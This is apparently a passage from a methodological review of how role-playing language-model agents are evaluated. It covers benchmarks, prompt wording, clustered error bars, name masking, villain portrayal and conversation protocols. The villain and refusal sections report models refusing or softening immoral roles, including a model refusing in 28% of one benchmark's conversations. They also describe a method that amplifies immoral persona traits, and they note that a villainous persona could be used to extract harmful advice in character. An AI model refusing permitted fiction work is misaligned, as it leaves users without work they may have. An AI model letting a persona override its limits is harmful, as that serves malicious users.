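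The test had 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character should be able to answer 2,442 of them and should decline the other 1,944. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean of the accuracies on these two groups, so an agent cannot score well by answering everything or refusing everything. All versions ran on GPT-5 mini.

| Version | Correct answers (%) | Correct refusals (%) | Combined score |
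|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Same facts, no visibility rule | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Same facts, random labels | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |
| BookWorld, the best rival system | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |

Random labels are a particularly good control. The agent has the same facts and the same mechanism for restricting them, so its low score shows that the gain depends on accurate labels. The size of the gain is harder to trust, because judgements about who could know a fact determine both what the agent may retrieve and which questions it should decline. The researchers checked both sets of judgements themselves, without independent annotators. An agent that follows the labels will therefore tend to agree with the answer key even where another reader of the novel would not.

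An effect size also depends on the baseline. Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *PsyMem*, trained a small Qwen model for role-play with and without examples of retrieved memories. The model scored 91.8 for its use of memory when trained with the examples and 53.0 when trained without them, a difference of almost 39 points. But it had scored 85.6 before any of this training, so most of the gain seems to come from restoring an ability that the rest of the training had damaged.

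### Wording, format and protocol

Researchers also make smaller choices that they may not think of as part of the design. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counts nine common ways to write a demographic persona. For example, a prompt can tell the model that it is a Hispanic woman, ask it to think of one, or only use the name Ms. Garcia. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that persona wording, memory truncation, the available tools and the interaction protocol can dominate a simulation's results unnoticed.

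The evidence on the effect of prompt wording is mixed. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tested variants of the sentence "You are a native {Language} speaker" in 12 languages. The wording changed the size and statistical significance of the main differences between these personas and replies written in the native language, but not their direction. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) found that plain and formal paraphrases gave almost identical emotional responses, whereas deleting the personality description removed the difference between neurotic and stable characters. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found only a modest effect from rewording the instruction to answer in role. Yi and colleagues compared "You are the character of" with "You are playing the role of" and found that average scores differed by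 at most 0.06.

Paraphrasing a prompt without changing its meaning often has little effect, but instructions that change the model's understanding of its task can have a large one. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave simulated people trick questions with tempting wrong answers that real people often choose. The simulated people made none of these errors when only the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, or the amount of conversation history in the prompt was varied. They gave such answers, 10.2% of the time, only when the prompt said that plausible wrong answers were correct role performance. An evaluator who saw only one of these prompts might draw the wrong conclusion about what the model can portray.

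The interaction protocol can reverse a result. Tang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare scenes written with ReverieMem to scenes written from a plain character profile. With GPT-5 mini, the judge preferred ReverieMem on character fidelity in 92.8% of comparisons when the characters followed a script and 97.3% when they improvised. With DeepSeek-V4 Pro, it preferred ReverieMem in 57.4% of comparisons with a script but only 30.4% without one. Without a script, the same memory therefore helped GPT-5 mini but apparently hurt DeepSeek.

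### How a ranking of models can reverse

An invented example shows why this matters for leaderboards. Two models each play Socrates, first with a plain persona and then with a memory of his earlier conversations. The scores are out of 100.

| | Plain persona | Persona and memory | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Model B | 62 | 82 | 20 |

Model A leads by 8 points with the plain persona, and Model B leads by 8 with the memory. Averaging the two designs gives both models 72, which hides the difference.

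Suppose one team publishes a score only for Model A with the plain persona, and another only for Model B with the memory. Readers see a gap of 12 points and want to know how much of it comes from the model. Changing the model first lowers the score by 8 points, and adding the memory then raises it by 20. Adding the memory first raises the score by 4 points, and changing the model then raises it by 8. The model's contribution is therefore either minus 8 or plus 8 points, and readers can't tell which from the two published scores.

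Rankings of real models can also reverse when the agent design changes. On CharacterEval, Feng and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored higher than the 32-billion one when replying directly (3.08 to 2.96) but lower when using chain-of-thought (2.99 to 3.04). These gaps are small enough to be noise. Liu and colleagues found a larger reversal, between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, when they compared agent designs on replicated human studies.

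When two agents differ in both model and design, testing each model with each design separates the two effects. Someone who only wants to buy the better Socrates agent can compare the finished products, but that comparison doesn't show that the better agent has the better model.

### A thousand replies from twenty characters

Even a well-controlled comparison can look more precise than it is. Suppose an evaluator collects 50 replies from each of 20 characters and finds that 80% of the 1,000 replies are in character. The usual formula for a percentage gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

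That formula assumes 1,000 independent observations, but replies from the same character are not independent, because they share a persona and some characters are harder to play than others. An agent that can't play a sarcastic character will probably fail in many of that character's 50 replies, and the later failures add little information. At the extreme, if all of a character's replies succeed or fail together, the evaluator effectively has 20 observations, one per character.

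Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for data of this kind. In essence, the evaluator adds up how far each character's replies fall above or below the overall average and squares that total. The evaluator then sums the squares across characters, takes the square root, and divides by the number of replies to get the standard error. If the success rates of the 20 characters have a standard deviation of 12 points, the clustered standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 1.3. The 1,000 replies then carry about as much information as 220 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered error three times the ordinary one.

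An evaluator can get an interval without the formula by resampling characters, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Group the replies by character.
2. Draw 20 characters at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average all the replies of the characters drawn, counting a character's replies again each time he or she is drawn.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

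In the example, the interval would run from roughly 75% to 85%. To compare two agents that played the same characters, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores for each character and resample those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some characters being harder for both agents. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes paired, clustered and bootstrap intervals. With only 20 characters, any such interval is approximate and may be somewhat too narrow. Writing more characters helps much more than collecting more replies from the same ones.

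Results sometimes need to be grouped by something larger than a character. Characters from the same novel share a plot and an author, so the 4,386 questions used to evaluate ReverieMem may be closer to eight observations than to thousands. Tang and colleagues report that the full system beat both altered versions on all eight books. If each book were a coin toss, the full system would beat a given version on all eight only once in 256 tries, so its consistency across books is better evidence than the number of questions. The Smallville rankings are also grouped, because the 100 evaluators judged 25 agents from a single run of the town.

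### What a fair comparison has to disclose

Readers need enough detail to rebuild each configuration and to see what differed between them. A report should include:

- the exact model version, the temperature and whether reasoning was on
- the full persona text and every other instruction, since a single sentence can change the behaviour under test
- what the memory contained, how the agent retrieved it and how much conversation history it kept
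- the interaction protocol, including any script and the model that played the other speaker
- the number of characters, conversations and replies, with scores per character and an interval that allows for the grouping
- the number of complete runs and how much their results varied
- the cost of each design, because an agent that makes more model calls may owe its advantage to the extra computation

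The team should also report how many designs it tried and how it chose the one it published. If a team tests ten personas for its own agent and one for its rival's, the result reflects the extra tuning as much as the quality of the agent. For example, in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, the researchers decided before the runs that two of their models would use whichever persona format, numbers or words, brought the answers closer to human data, and would use numbers if the difference was below 0.02. The chosen format still has an advantage on the data used to choose it, so the final comparison should use characters that were not used in the choice.

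## Choosing characters and test material

The choice of characters affects what a score means. If an agent playing Socrates gives a good answer about his trial, the model may have worked it out from the persona or remembered it from Plato. An invented character avoids this ambiguity. For example, if an agent playing an invented bus driver correctly names the tablets he stopped taking, the answer must have come from the persona. The choice of questions also affects what a score means, because a trait that no question brings out can't be scored.

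### Famous, invented, private and typical characters

| Character | What replies can be compared with | What a good score shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous (Socrates, Harry Potter) | Books, scripts, biographies | The agent can play this character | The model may remember the character |
| Invented (the bus driver) | The persona | The agent can work from a description | Nothing settles what the persona leaves open |
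| Real private individual | That person's own answers and messages | The agent can imitate this person in the situations tested | Data and consent are hard to get |
| Type (a first-year student) | The range of answers within the group | The agent resembles the group | No single answer is right, and stereotypes can pass for accuracy |

Benchmarks rely heavily on famous fictional characters because the books and scripts they appear in supply both the persona and the reference answers. These characters suit a product that lets fans talk to Harry Potter, since fans expect the model to remember the novels. They are less useful for predicting how the same model would play an unknown customer. Private individuals would be the most relevant test for a digital twin, but *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* notes that good data about them is hard to collect at scale. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026)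 add in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* that adapting personas to real people would require explicit consent and stronger protections.

If a character appears in a model's training data, the test is contaminated. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes contamination as test questions, or information about them, leaking into a model's training and inflating its score. The training data may include the novel a character comes from, and it may also include the benchmark's own questions and answers. New characters avoid both problems until someone publishes them. Famous characters need new or private questions, because training on even rephrased test questions can raise a score.

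*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested how well models answer questions about popular films from memory. Given only a film's title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered 39% to 41% of the questions correctly, against about 25% for guessing. They did better on much-discussed topics, such as symbolism, than on visual details. The researchers then discarded 151 of their 779 questions to bring the score from memory down to the level of guessing. Role-play evaluators could do the same by asking their questions with only the character's name in the prompt. Questions the model answers correctly that way reveal little about how well it uses a persona.

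### Hiding the character's name

In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen tested how much a character's famous name contributes to role-playing performance. They replaced the name throughout the prompt with a placeholder meaning "anonymous character", changed nothing else, and restored the name before scoring. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on two benchmarks. CharacterEval supplied 8,032 questions about its 77 Chinese characters, and a reward model scored the replies from 1 to 5. RoleAgentBench supplied 1,467 questions about 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts. GPT-4o mini compared the named and masked replies to these questions in both orders, and a reply counted as the winner only if it won both times.

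The table gives the average of CharacterEval's five measures of character consistency.

| Model | Name shown | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |

Only GPT-4o's drop is statistically significant, and it is less than a tenth of a point. GPT-4o did worse without the name on all twelve CharacterEval measures that Peng and Chen report, and five of those drops were significant. Gemini did worse on eleven and Llama on eight, but none of their drops was significant.

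On RoleAgentBench, all three models' replies won more often when the character was named than when the name was masked. However, the judge's instructions named the character and told the judge to favour replies that showed more knowledge and memories of the role. A reply could therefore win by including a detail that the model had memorised from a film.

Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from models' memory of names, and that masked tests are fairer and generalise better to unfamiliar people. Most of the results point in that direction, but the differences on CharacterEval are too small to suggest that famous names account for much of the scores. The pattern also does not fit the idea that names mainly helped models recall facts. GPT-4o lost most on the character's behaviour, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607, while its three knowledge measures fell by about 0.05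 each and Llama's rose slightly.

But the small drop doesn't show that memory is unimportant either, because the masking was incomplete. Friends' names stayed in the prompt, so a masked Harry Potter still had friends called Ron and Hermione. In one published reply, a masked Draco Malfoy talks about Longbottom's Remembrall and calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor". A model that knows the books could easily guess who he is. Peng and Chen acknowledge that models may infer identities from such clues. An evaluator could check how often this happens by asking the model to name each masked character, then analyse the results separately for the characters it failed to recognise.

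The placeholder itself may also have had an effect, since "anonymous character" is an odd name and might lead to a flat performance. Giving the character an ordinary made-up name would separate the effect of losing a famous name from the effect of losing any name.

### Adding a personality description

Peng and Chen also tested whether describing the character's personality improves masked role-play. They added either a four-letter Myers–Briggs type, such as INTJ, or scores on the Big Five, a set of personality traits that includes extraversion. These came from a questionnaire the agent answered in character, another model's ratings of the agent's answers to interview questions, or fans' votes on the character's personality on a website.

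With Myers–Briggs types from the questionnaire, GPT-4o's average score for character consistency rose from 2.801 to 2.975. It rose to 2.960 with types from the interview and to 2.875 with types from the fans' votes, and all three gains were significant. Gemini's average rose by at most 0.035 and Llama's fell by at most 0.014, neither significantly. Peng and Chen describe the benefit as consistent across models, but on CharacterEval it is clear only for GPT-4o.

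The character's behaviour, one of the five measures, accounted for over 90% of GPT-4o's gain with the questionnaire, rising from 2.541 to 3.337. A separate measure of varied expression rose from 2.020 to 2.938, while empathy, fluency and factual accuracy fell somewhat. The questionnaire could hardly have added facts about the character, because the agent filled it in using the same masked persona. More likely, the extra text made the agent's performance livelier. In the Malfoy example, the character scoffs and crosses his arms in the version with a personality type but not in the plain masked version.

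According to the poster for *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, the version with a personality description won more often than it lost in 29 of 36 comparisons on RoleAgentBench. In every comparison with Llama, more than half of the pairs were ties. Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter series also preferred Gemini's replies with a personality description, but they judged only five characters, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42 on one task and 0.31 on the other. They did not compare named with masked replies, so no human judges checked the effect of hiding the name.

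### Characters the model has never met

Inventing new characters avoids the leaks that remain after masking. Jun and colleagues compared 109 characters from 34 well-known films, dramas and animations with 102 invented ones, using the same 28-field form for all. On PersonaGym, which scores replies to single questions out of 5, the two groups' scores differed by at most 0.07 for each of five models. In longer scenes with several characters, the invented ones scored slightly higher, but the difference was significant for only one model.

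This fits the small effects of masking, but a language model wrote the stories behind the invented characters, so those characters may be more conventional and easier to play than ones created by human authors. Jun and colleagues also caution that their result applies to detailed personas, and theirs averaged 550 to 620 words. A famous name could matter much more if the persona were a single sentence.

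Invented facts can also reveal where an answer came from. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether characters use information they couldn't have. In one scene, two mechanics speaking Spanish mention a mirror hidden in a warehouse, and a character who doesn't know the language is close enough to hear them. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang's measure is the share of replies that mention the scene's own fact minus the share that mention the twin's:

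net use = P(own fact) − P(twin's fact)

A character who always guesses "the basement" will be right in one version and wrong in the other, so guesses cancel out. In 96 scenes set in invented communities, 11 open-weight models showed a net use of 75 percentage points when the character couldn't hear the speech and 36 points when the character didn't know the language. These characters could not have been in any model's training data, so the leaked facts must have come from the prompt. In a related test, five of six proprietary models rarely leaked such facts.

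### Questions that bring a trait out

*CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) distinguishes dense traits, which show in nearly every reply, from sparse ones, which appear only when the conversation elicits them. If the character is a bus driver, for example, whether he sounds like a person is a dense trait, while what he knows about his father's illness is sparse.

The benchmark has 22,859 scored replies from 3,956 characters, including fictional characters, celebrities, animals and everyday people. To test sparse traits, Zhou and colleagues write a question about a piece of information from the persona or the earlier conversation. For example, if the persona places a character in seventeenth-century England, the user might ask whether he is familiar with computers. To test believability, which is dense, they take the user's next turn from the original conversation. They also class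 morality as dense, but they had to write provocative questions to test it, presumably because polite conversation seldom challenges a character's morals.

Giving the judge the target also helps it score. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the target from the judge they had trained, the correlation between its scores and human scores for memory in Chinese conversations fell from 0.80 to 0.32.

Two of their designs treat the model's memory of a character in opposite ways. To test factual accuracy, they give the agent a brief profile of a celebrity and ask about details from a longer one, so the agent has to rely on the model's memory. To test control over behaviour, they replace the character's usual behaviour in the persona with one of 130 other descriptions, chosen at random, so an agent that falls back on the familiar version of the character will lose marks.

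Targeted questions show whether an agent can display a trait when asked about it, but not how the agent behaves unprompted. The bus driver would answer a question about his father perfectly, and the test would miss his fault, which is in what he volunteers. A test therefore also needs some ordinary conversation.

CharacterBench also provides evidence that results for fictional characters may not carry over to other characters. Ten people talked to ten models playing various characters and rated the models. Zhou and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from three benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

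| Benchmark | Fictional characters | Other characters |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| SocialBench | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| CharacterBench | 0.83 | 0.53 |

With only ten models, these correlations are imprecise, and −0.34 could easily be chance. But all three benchmarks, including CharacterBench, whose own developers ran the test, agreed less with people on the non-fictional characters. A ranking based on novels is therefore a poor guide for a company choosing a model to play a colleague or customer.

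### Villains and roles with the wrong values

Some characters are hard for a model to play because they want things its training discourages. Yi and colleagues built a test set of 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels, to see how fidelity changes as characters become less moral.

| Moral level | Average fidelity score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
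| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness already seems to cause most of the difficulty. Models sometimes make characters too aggressive rather than too gentle. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, whereas GLM-4.6 kept the characters' calculated smiles and subtle provocations. Both models date from 2025, so the example is weak evidence of how current models would play the scene.

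Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, citing the heavy deductions for characters with traits such as deceit and manipulation. Their table of traits doesn't fully fit this explanation. Loyal characters among the moral paragons lost an average of 3.43 points, slightly more than manipulative villains (3.39) or cruel ones (3.33), and there is no obvious reason safety training would make loyalty harder to portray.

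Jun and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing two versions of the same model, OLMo 3.1, before and after it was trained on people's preferences between replies. Afterward, character fidelity rose from 15.9 to 16.7 in scenes with mostly moral characters but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in scenes with mostly immoral ones. The training seems to have made immoral characters harder to play. But the immoral scenes already had a lower overall score before the training, so it isn't the whole explanation. Immoral personas also contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write well.

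All five models that Jun and colleagues tested scored lower on immoral characters than on moral ones, on both benchmarks. On PersonaGym the gap was 0.20 to 0.35 points, but part of it may exist because PersonaGym's average includes a score for avoiding toxicity.

*RoleCDE* tests decisions instead of dialogue. GPT-4o expanded each of 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of people, such as a trade compliance officer, into a profile with a scenario. It then wrote conventional moral values for the scenario and a personal value that opposed them. After the researchers removed faulty cases, 23,871 dilemmas remained, at three levels of difficulty. The agent chooses between two options and explains its choice. The main score is the share of dilemmas in which it takes the role's side.

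Only five of 17 models took the role's side in more than half of the dilemmas. GPT-4.1 did so most often, in 59%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often, in 13%. The difficulty of the dilemma made little difference. The researchers conclude that models fall back on their trained values even when the role calls for something else.

The dilemmas are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the numbers, because the personal values need not suit the character. One profile describes a community leader who connects her neighbours and often reports local issues. GPT-4o gave her the value of putting personal gain above the community, so the benchmark penalises an agent that has her protect neighbourhood harmony, even though that agent has played her well on any ordinary reading of the profile. Human annotators checked whether the two sets of values conflicted, but their instructions did not ask whether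 the personal value fitted the character. The score is better understood as measuring whether the agent obeys a stated value, even one that conflicts with the rest of the persona.

A simpler problem is that the role's choice is always option B, so a model that tends to pick the first option will look principled. The same flaw affects the proposed remedy, in which the researchers fine-tuned small models on answers that took the role's side. After this training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, took the role's side in at least 80% of dilemmas in every category of role, up from at most 15% in any category. Since every training answer chose B, the model may partly have learned to choose B. Shuffling the options would show whether it had.

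### Whether a refusal or a softer portrayal is a failure

Benchmarks differ on whether an agent playing an immoral character should act morally, so the same behavior could fail one test and pass another. Yi and colleagues deduct points when a cruel king shows unexpected mercy. CharacterBench's morality robustness measure rewards an agent for keeping good morals even when its persona is toxic.

The case for calling it a failure is that someone asked for a villain and did not get one. A novelist can't use a murderer who apologises, and trainee nurses can't practise calming a hostile patient who is never hostile. Yi and colleagues add that simulations for social science need the full range of human behaviour, including its worse parts. A convincing villain also need not produce much dangerous text. Jun and colleagues tested a method that strengthens the immoral parts of a persona. At each step,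 the model scores the possible next words with the full persona (z_full) and again with the immoral fields removed (z_clean), and the method amplifies the difference:

z_new = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean), with α = 1

With Qwen3-8B, this raised the fidelity score in scenes with mostly immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4. The share of immoral characters' lines that a safety classifier flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.69%.

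On the other hand, if a villainous persona could override a model's limits, anyone who wanted harmful advice could write one and ask for the advice in character. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful villain. They also checked lines one at a time, which would miss a character who gradually persuades someone over a long conversation. Benchmarks also influence training. A developer who wanted a high RoleCDE score would have to train models to put an assigned value ahead of legality or fairness, and the models might then do the same outside fiction.

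The two sides are partly talking about different things. A poisoner in a play has to be frightening, but the audience doesn't need a working recipe. Leaving out the recipe doesn't weaken the portrayal, so an evaluator shouldn't mark it down. Turning the poisoner into a harmless, misunderstood character is a failure of character fidelity, even if a company has good reasons to prefer it in an app for children.

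A written specification can set the limits of a role. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in five roles. One was a game antagonist who must stay menacing and in character while respecting a player's safety signals. The researchers generated conversations that combined different kinds of user behaviour with each of the role's four rules, so that the test would not depend on which difficult users they happened to think of. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, continued despite the player's signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character. Both are failures under the specification, but a single score for menace would have favoured the agents that ignored the player.

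Refusals need a separate count for a similar reason. Suppose one agent refuses 20 of 100 villain scenes and averages 4.0 out of 5 on the rest, while another plays all 100 and averages 3.2. If a refusal scores zero, both agents average 3.2. A novelist might choose the first and rewrite the missing scenes, but a game studio would probably need the second, because players would notice if a villain refused to respond in a fifth of the scenes.

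## Running the test conversation

An evaluator needs something to talk to the agent before there is behaviour to score, and the choice of partner affects the result. In the bus driver example, the evaluator could show the agent half of an old interview and collect its next reply, or have a simulated student interview the driver from start to finish. One model could play the driver, his wife and the doctor. A tester could also enter a simulated waiting room and sit down next to the driver.

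| Method | Who supplies the other side | What stays the same for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dialogue | A finished transcript | Every word before the reply |
| Simulated user | Another language model | The user's goal and instructions |
| Acted scene | The model under test, in the other roles | Setting, cast and motives |
| Probe | An evaluator agent inside the simulated world | The behaviour to be tested |

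### One reply to a fixed dialogue

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Take a conversation from a novel, a chat log or a writer, and cut it off just before the character speaks.
2. Give the agent the persona and the conversation up to that point.
3. Collect one reply.
4. Score the reply by itself or against what the character originally said.

Every agent responds to the same transcript, so the conversation can't be harder for one than for another. But no agent has to continue from its own earlier replies. An agent that would have revealed the driver's whole history in the first minute receives a transcript in which he held it back, and that transcript also contains examples of how the driver should talk.

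*Beyond Borrowed Histories* measured how much the earlier turns of a fixed dialogue affect an agent's score. The study took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's lines, and rewrote the character's earlier lines to be better or worse. Four agents then continued each version. On a five-point scale, the better history raised their average score by about 0.21 and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13. A score from a fixed dialogue therefore partly reflects the quality of lines the agent didn't write. A larger experiment suggests that agents don't all gain equally from a better history, so the choice of history could also change their ranking.

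### A conversation with a simulated user

That experiment comes from Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *RMTBench*, a benchmark that fixes only the user's half of the conversation. It has 80 characters and more than 8,000 user lines in English and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the lines, mostly around what a user might want:

- to learn about the character
- to see whether the character stays in role, for instance by asking which company developed it
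- to get help that suits the character, such as philosophical guidance from Socrates
- to have preferences remembered, so that someone choosing between Finland, Australia and Egypt who dislikes heat and had a bad time in Melbourne hears "Finland"
- to provoke the character with insults or intrusive questions, which get worse over five turns

Human inspectors removed poor lines, and the researchers built each conversation by joining four randomly chosen blocks, for a total of more than 20 rounds. The agent answers each line in turn, with its earlier replies kept in the history, and an LLM judge scores its replies.

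Every agent thus gets the same questions, and the answers in its conversation history are its own. In a variant, Xiang and colleagues used answers written by ChatGPT-4o instead, and the scores of five models rose by about 4 points out of 100 on average. The weaker models gained most, because the history gave them examples to imitate. In English, Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen2.5 72B by 71.7 to 68.3 when each model wrote its own replies, but lost by 73.5 to 76.4 when ChatGPT-4o wrote them.

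Long conversations also reveal declines in a model's performance. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 74.4 in the first round and 57.2 in the last, while the much stronger Qwen2.5-Max fell only from 82.5 to 80.6. Scoring only a single early reply would have missed most of the eventual gap between the two models.

The drawback is that RMTBench's user turns are prewritten, so they can't react to what the character says. If the bus driver mentions his tablets in his first reply, the student will still ask about them in the fifth turn. A user who has just been insulted may cheerfully change the subject, and such jumps are more likely where one block ends and the next begins.

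Gusev (2024), in *PingPong*, has a language model write the user's lines as the conversation unfolds. The procedure uses three roles:

1. The player, which is the model under test, receives a description of the character.
2. The interrogator, GPT-4o mini, receives a situation or goal, such as convincing the character that he is a bot. It does not see the character description.
3. The two talk for several turns.
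4. Two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, score every reply from 1 to 5 for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. They also record refusals. The benchmark averages their scores.

In an earlier version, one model was both interrogator and judge and could read the character description. Gusev separated the roles because real users seldom know a character's full profile, asking questions doesn't require an expensive model, and a good interrogator needs more randomness than a good judge.

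Each model has 64 conversations, one for each pairing of eight characters with eight situations. A complete test costs less than $3. Since the questions are new each time, a model can't have memorised them. The judges' averaged scores had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings in both English and Russian, higher than for either judge's scores alone.

Small differences in leaderboard scores don't reliably separate models. In English, the first and tenth models scored 4.65 and 4.50, with margins of 0.07 and 0.09. Those margins come from resampling, but 64 conversations with only eight characters are weak evidence of how a model would play a ninth. Refusals also complicate the ranking, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in English despite refusing to answer at some point in 28% of its conversations.

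### A scene in which one model plays every part

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, run the conversation without a user. They collected 771 novels and other books from a readers' list of favourites and had a language model extract 29,798 conversations involving 17,966 characters. The spoken lines come from the books, as do some of the actions and private thoughts, and the model inferred the rest. Each conversation has a description of the setting and of what each character wants.

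The test is called given-circumstance acting, after Konstantin Stanislavski's method of training actors by placing them in specified conditions. It uses 200 conversations from the last tenth of the books. Half of these conversations come from books that also supplied training data for the researchers' own models.

1. The model under test receives the setting, the character profiles and each character's motives.
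2. It plays all the characters, one at a time. No character can see another's motives or private thoughts.
3. A second model chooses who speaks next, and a third describes what happens around them.
4. The scene ends when the second model calls a stop or after 20 turns.
5. A judge, GPT-4o, compares the scene with the original and lists its flaws, giving each a severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe).

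The judge does this separately for four qualities: human-like behaviour, fidelity to the character, quality of the storyline and consistency with the original storyline. For each quality, the score is

s = 100 − 5 × (sum of the severities) + 1.5 × (number of messages)

A scene of 12 messages with three flaws of severity 2, 3 and 4 scores 100 − 45 + 18 = 73. The 18 is a bonus of 1.5 points per message, added because longer scenes give the judge more chances to find fault. The bonus also means that filler raises the score if the judge finds nothing wrong with it.

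GPT-4o had the highest average over the four qualities, 59.95. CoSER 70B, which the researchers made by training Llama 3.1 70B on the book conversations, scored 59.06, compared with 55.49 for the original Llama. These averages had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 over three runs, so the gain from training is much larger than the variation between runs, but GPT-4o's lead over CoSER 70B is small.

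GPT-4o's lead also depends on GPT-4o being the judge. Three people rated seven of the models on 60 scenes, giving CoSER 70B 6.8 out of 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2 and GPT-4o 5.0. Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge gives its own writing higher scores. They also measured how well each scoring method matched people's preferences between models. GPT-4o reached 68.6% as a judge, DeepSeek-R1 77.5%, and BLEU, a crude word-overlap score, 75.3%. BLEU may have done well because both it and the annotators had the original dialogue to compare with.

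Models still have room to improve on this test. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 65.9 for GPT-5.4 and 35.2 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Comparing these scores with the 2025 ones is risky, because a different judge would find different flaws.

Acted scenes can test loyalty, rivalry and silence among several characters, which an interview can't. Because one model plays every character, the result doesn't depend on the quality of a separate simulated user. However, a weak model also makes a weak partner, and the score applies to the whole scene rather than to any one character. If Watson gives Holmes nothing to respond to, Holmes may look dull. Comparing the scene with the book may also penalise a choice that is plausible for the character but differs from the novelist's.

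### A probe inside the agent's own world

Some behaviour rarely appears unless someone provokes it. A simulated family can live together for days without a broken promise, so a log of those days can't show how the grandmother would react to one. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the evaluator into the simulation as a family member.

Their test world is a household of five characters, and their 32 criteria are questions of the kind a game designer would ask. When someone asks a character to fetch a coffee, does he really fetch it, or refuse with a reason? Does a parent respond to a dangerous request with both warmth and an alternative? For each criterion, the evaluator agent works in a loop:

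1. It inspects the scene, the relationships and recent events.
2. It plans a situation that would show the behaviour.
3. It creates the situation by speaking and acting as a family member. It can't edit the world or control the other characters.
4. It watches what the character says and also what he does afterwards.
5. It gives a verdict of pass, fail or insufficient evidence, or tries another approach.

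"Insufficient" means that the situation never arose or that the response was too unclear to judge. A character that promises to fetch the coffee doesn't pass unless it acts on the promise, and one serious failure outweighs other successes. A separate check rejects leading probes. For example, if the criterion is whether a mother protects her child, the evaluator may tell her that the boy is reaching for a knife, but it may not warn the boy itself, because the test is whether the mother protects him.

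Ryu and colleagues compared this evaluator with one that read a finished log and one that could search the log. All three used the same model and the same rules for verdicts.

| Evaluator | Cases with a pass or fail verdict | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the log | 56% | 33% |
| Searches the log | 54% | 40% |
| Takes part in the world | 92% | 70% |

The advantage was largest for conflicts, where agreement rose from 17% to 96%. For memory, agreement reached only 33%, because the evidence was spread over a long history.

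The agreement figures count "insufficient" as wrong even when the log contained nothing relevant. Dividing agreement by coverage gives a rough estimate of accuracy when each evaluator reached a verdict, about 76% for the one taking part and 74% for the one searching the log. The benefit therefore seems to come from better evidence rather than better judgement, which is also how Ryu and colleagues explain it. The evaluator was also lenient, identifying 82% of the passes but only 60% of the failures.

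A probe, like a targeted question, doesn't show how the agent behaves unprompted, and its wording varies from one agent to the next. For the bus driver, a useful probe would be to ask one friendly, open question and then stay silent. If he recites his father's heart attack, the medical school has found the fault without waiting a month for examination results.

### Why free conversations are hard to compare

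Suppose two agents play the bus driver for the same simulated student. One says only that his chest feels tight, so the student asks about the stairs, the tablets and the family. The other volunteers all of this at once, so the student thanks him and leaves. The first agent answered several difficult questions and could have made a mistake on any of them, while the second answered only one question. Their average scores per reply therefore measure performance on different tests.

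Each reply shapes the next question, so small differences can grow. An agent that changes the subject may avoid a question about its weakest point, and one that amuses the user may get easier questions. More runs will not remove this effect, because it consistently results from how the agent behaves.

An agent's replies can steer the test conversation, and whether that influence counts as an error depends on what the score is for. Users of a companion app will experience whatever conversations the agent creates, so the score should reflect how well it steers them. A designer who wants to know whether a new memory system helps the agent recall a particular fact needs every test conversation to include a question about that fact.

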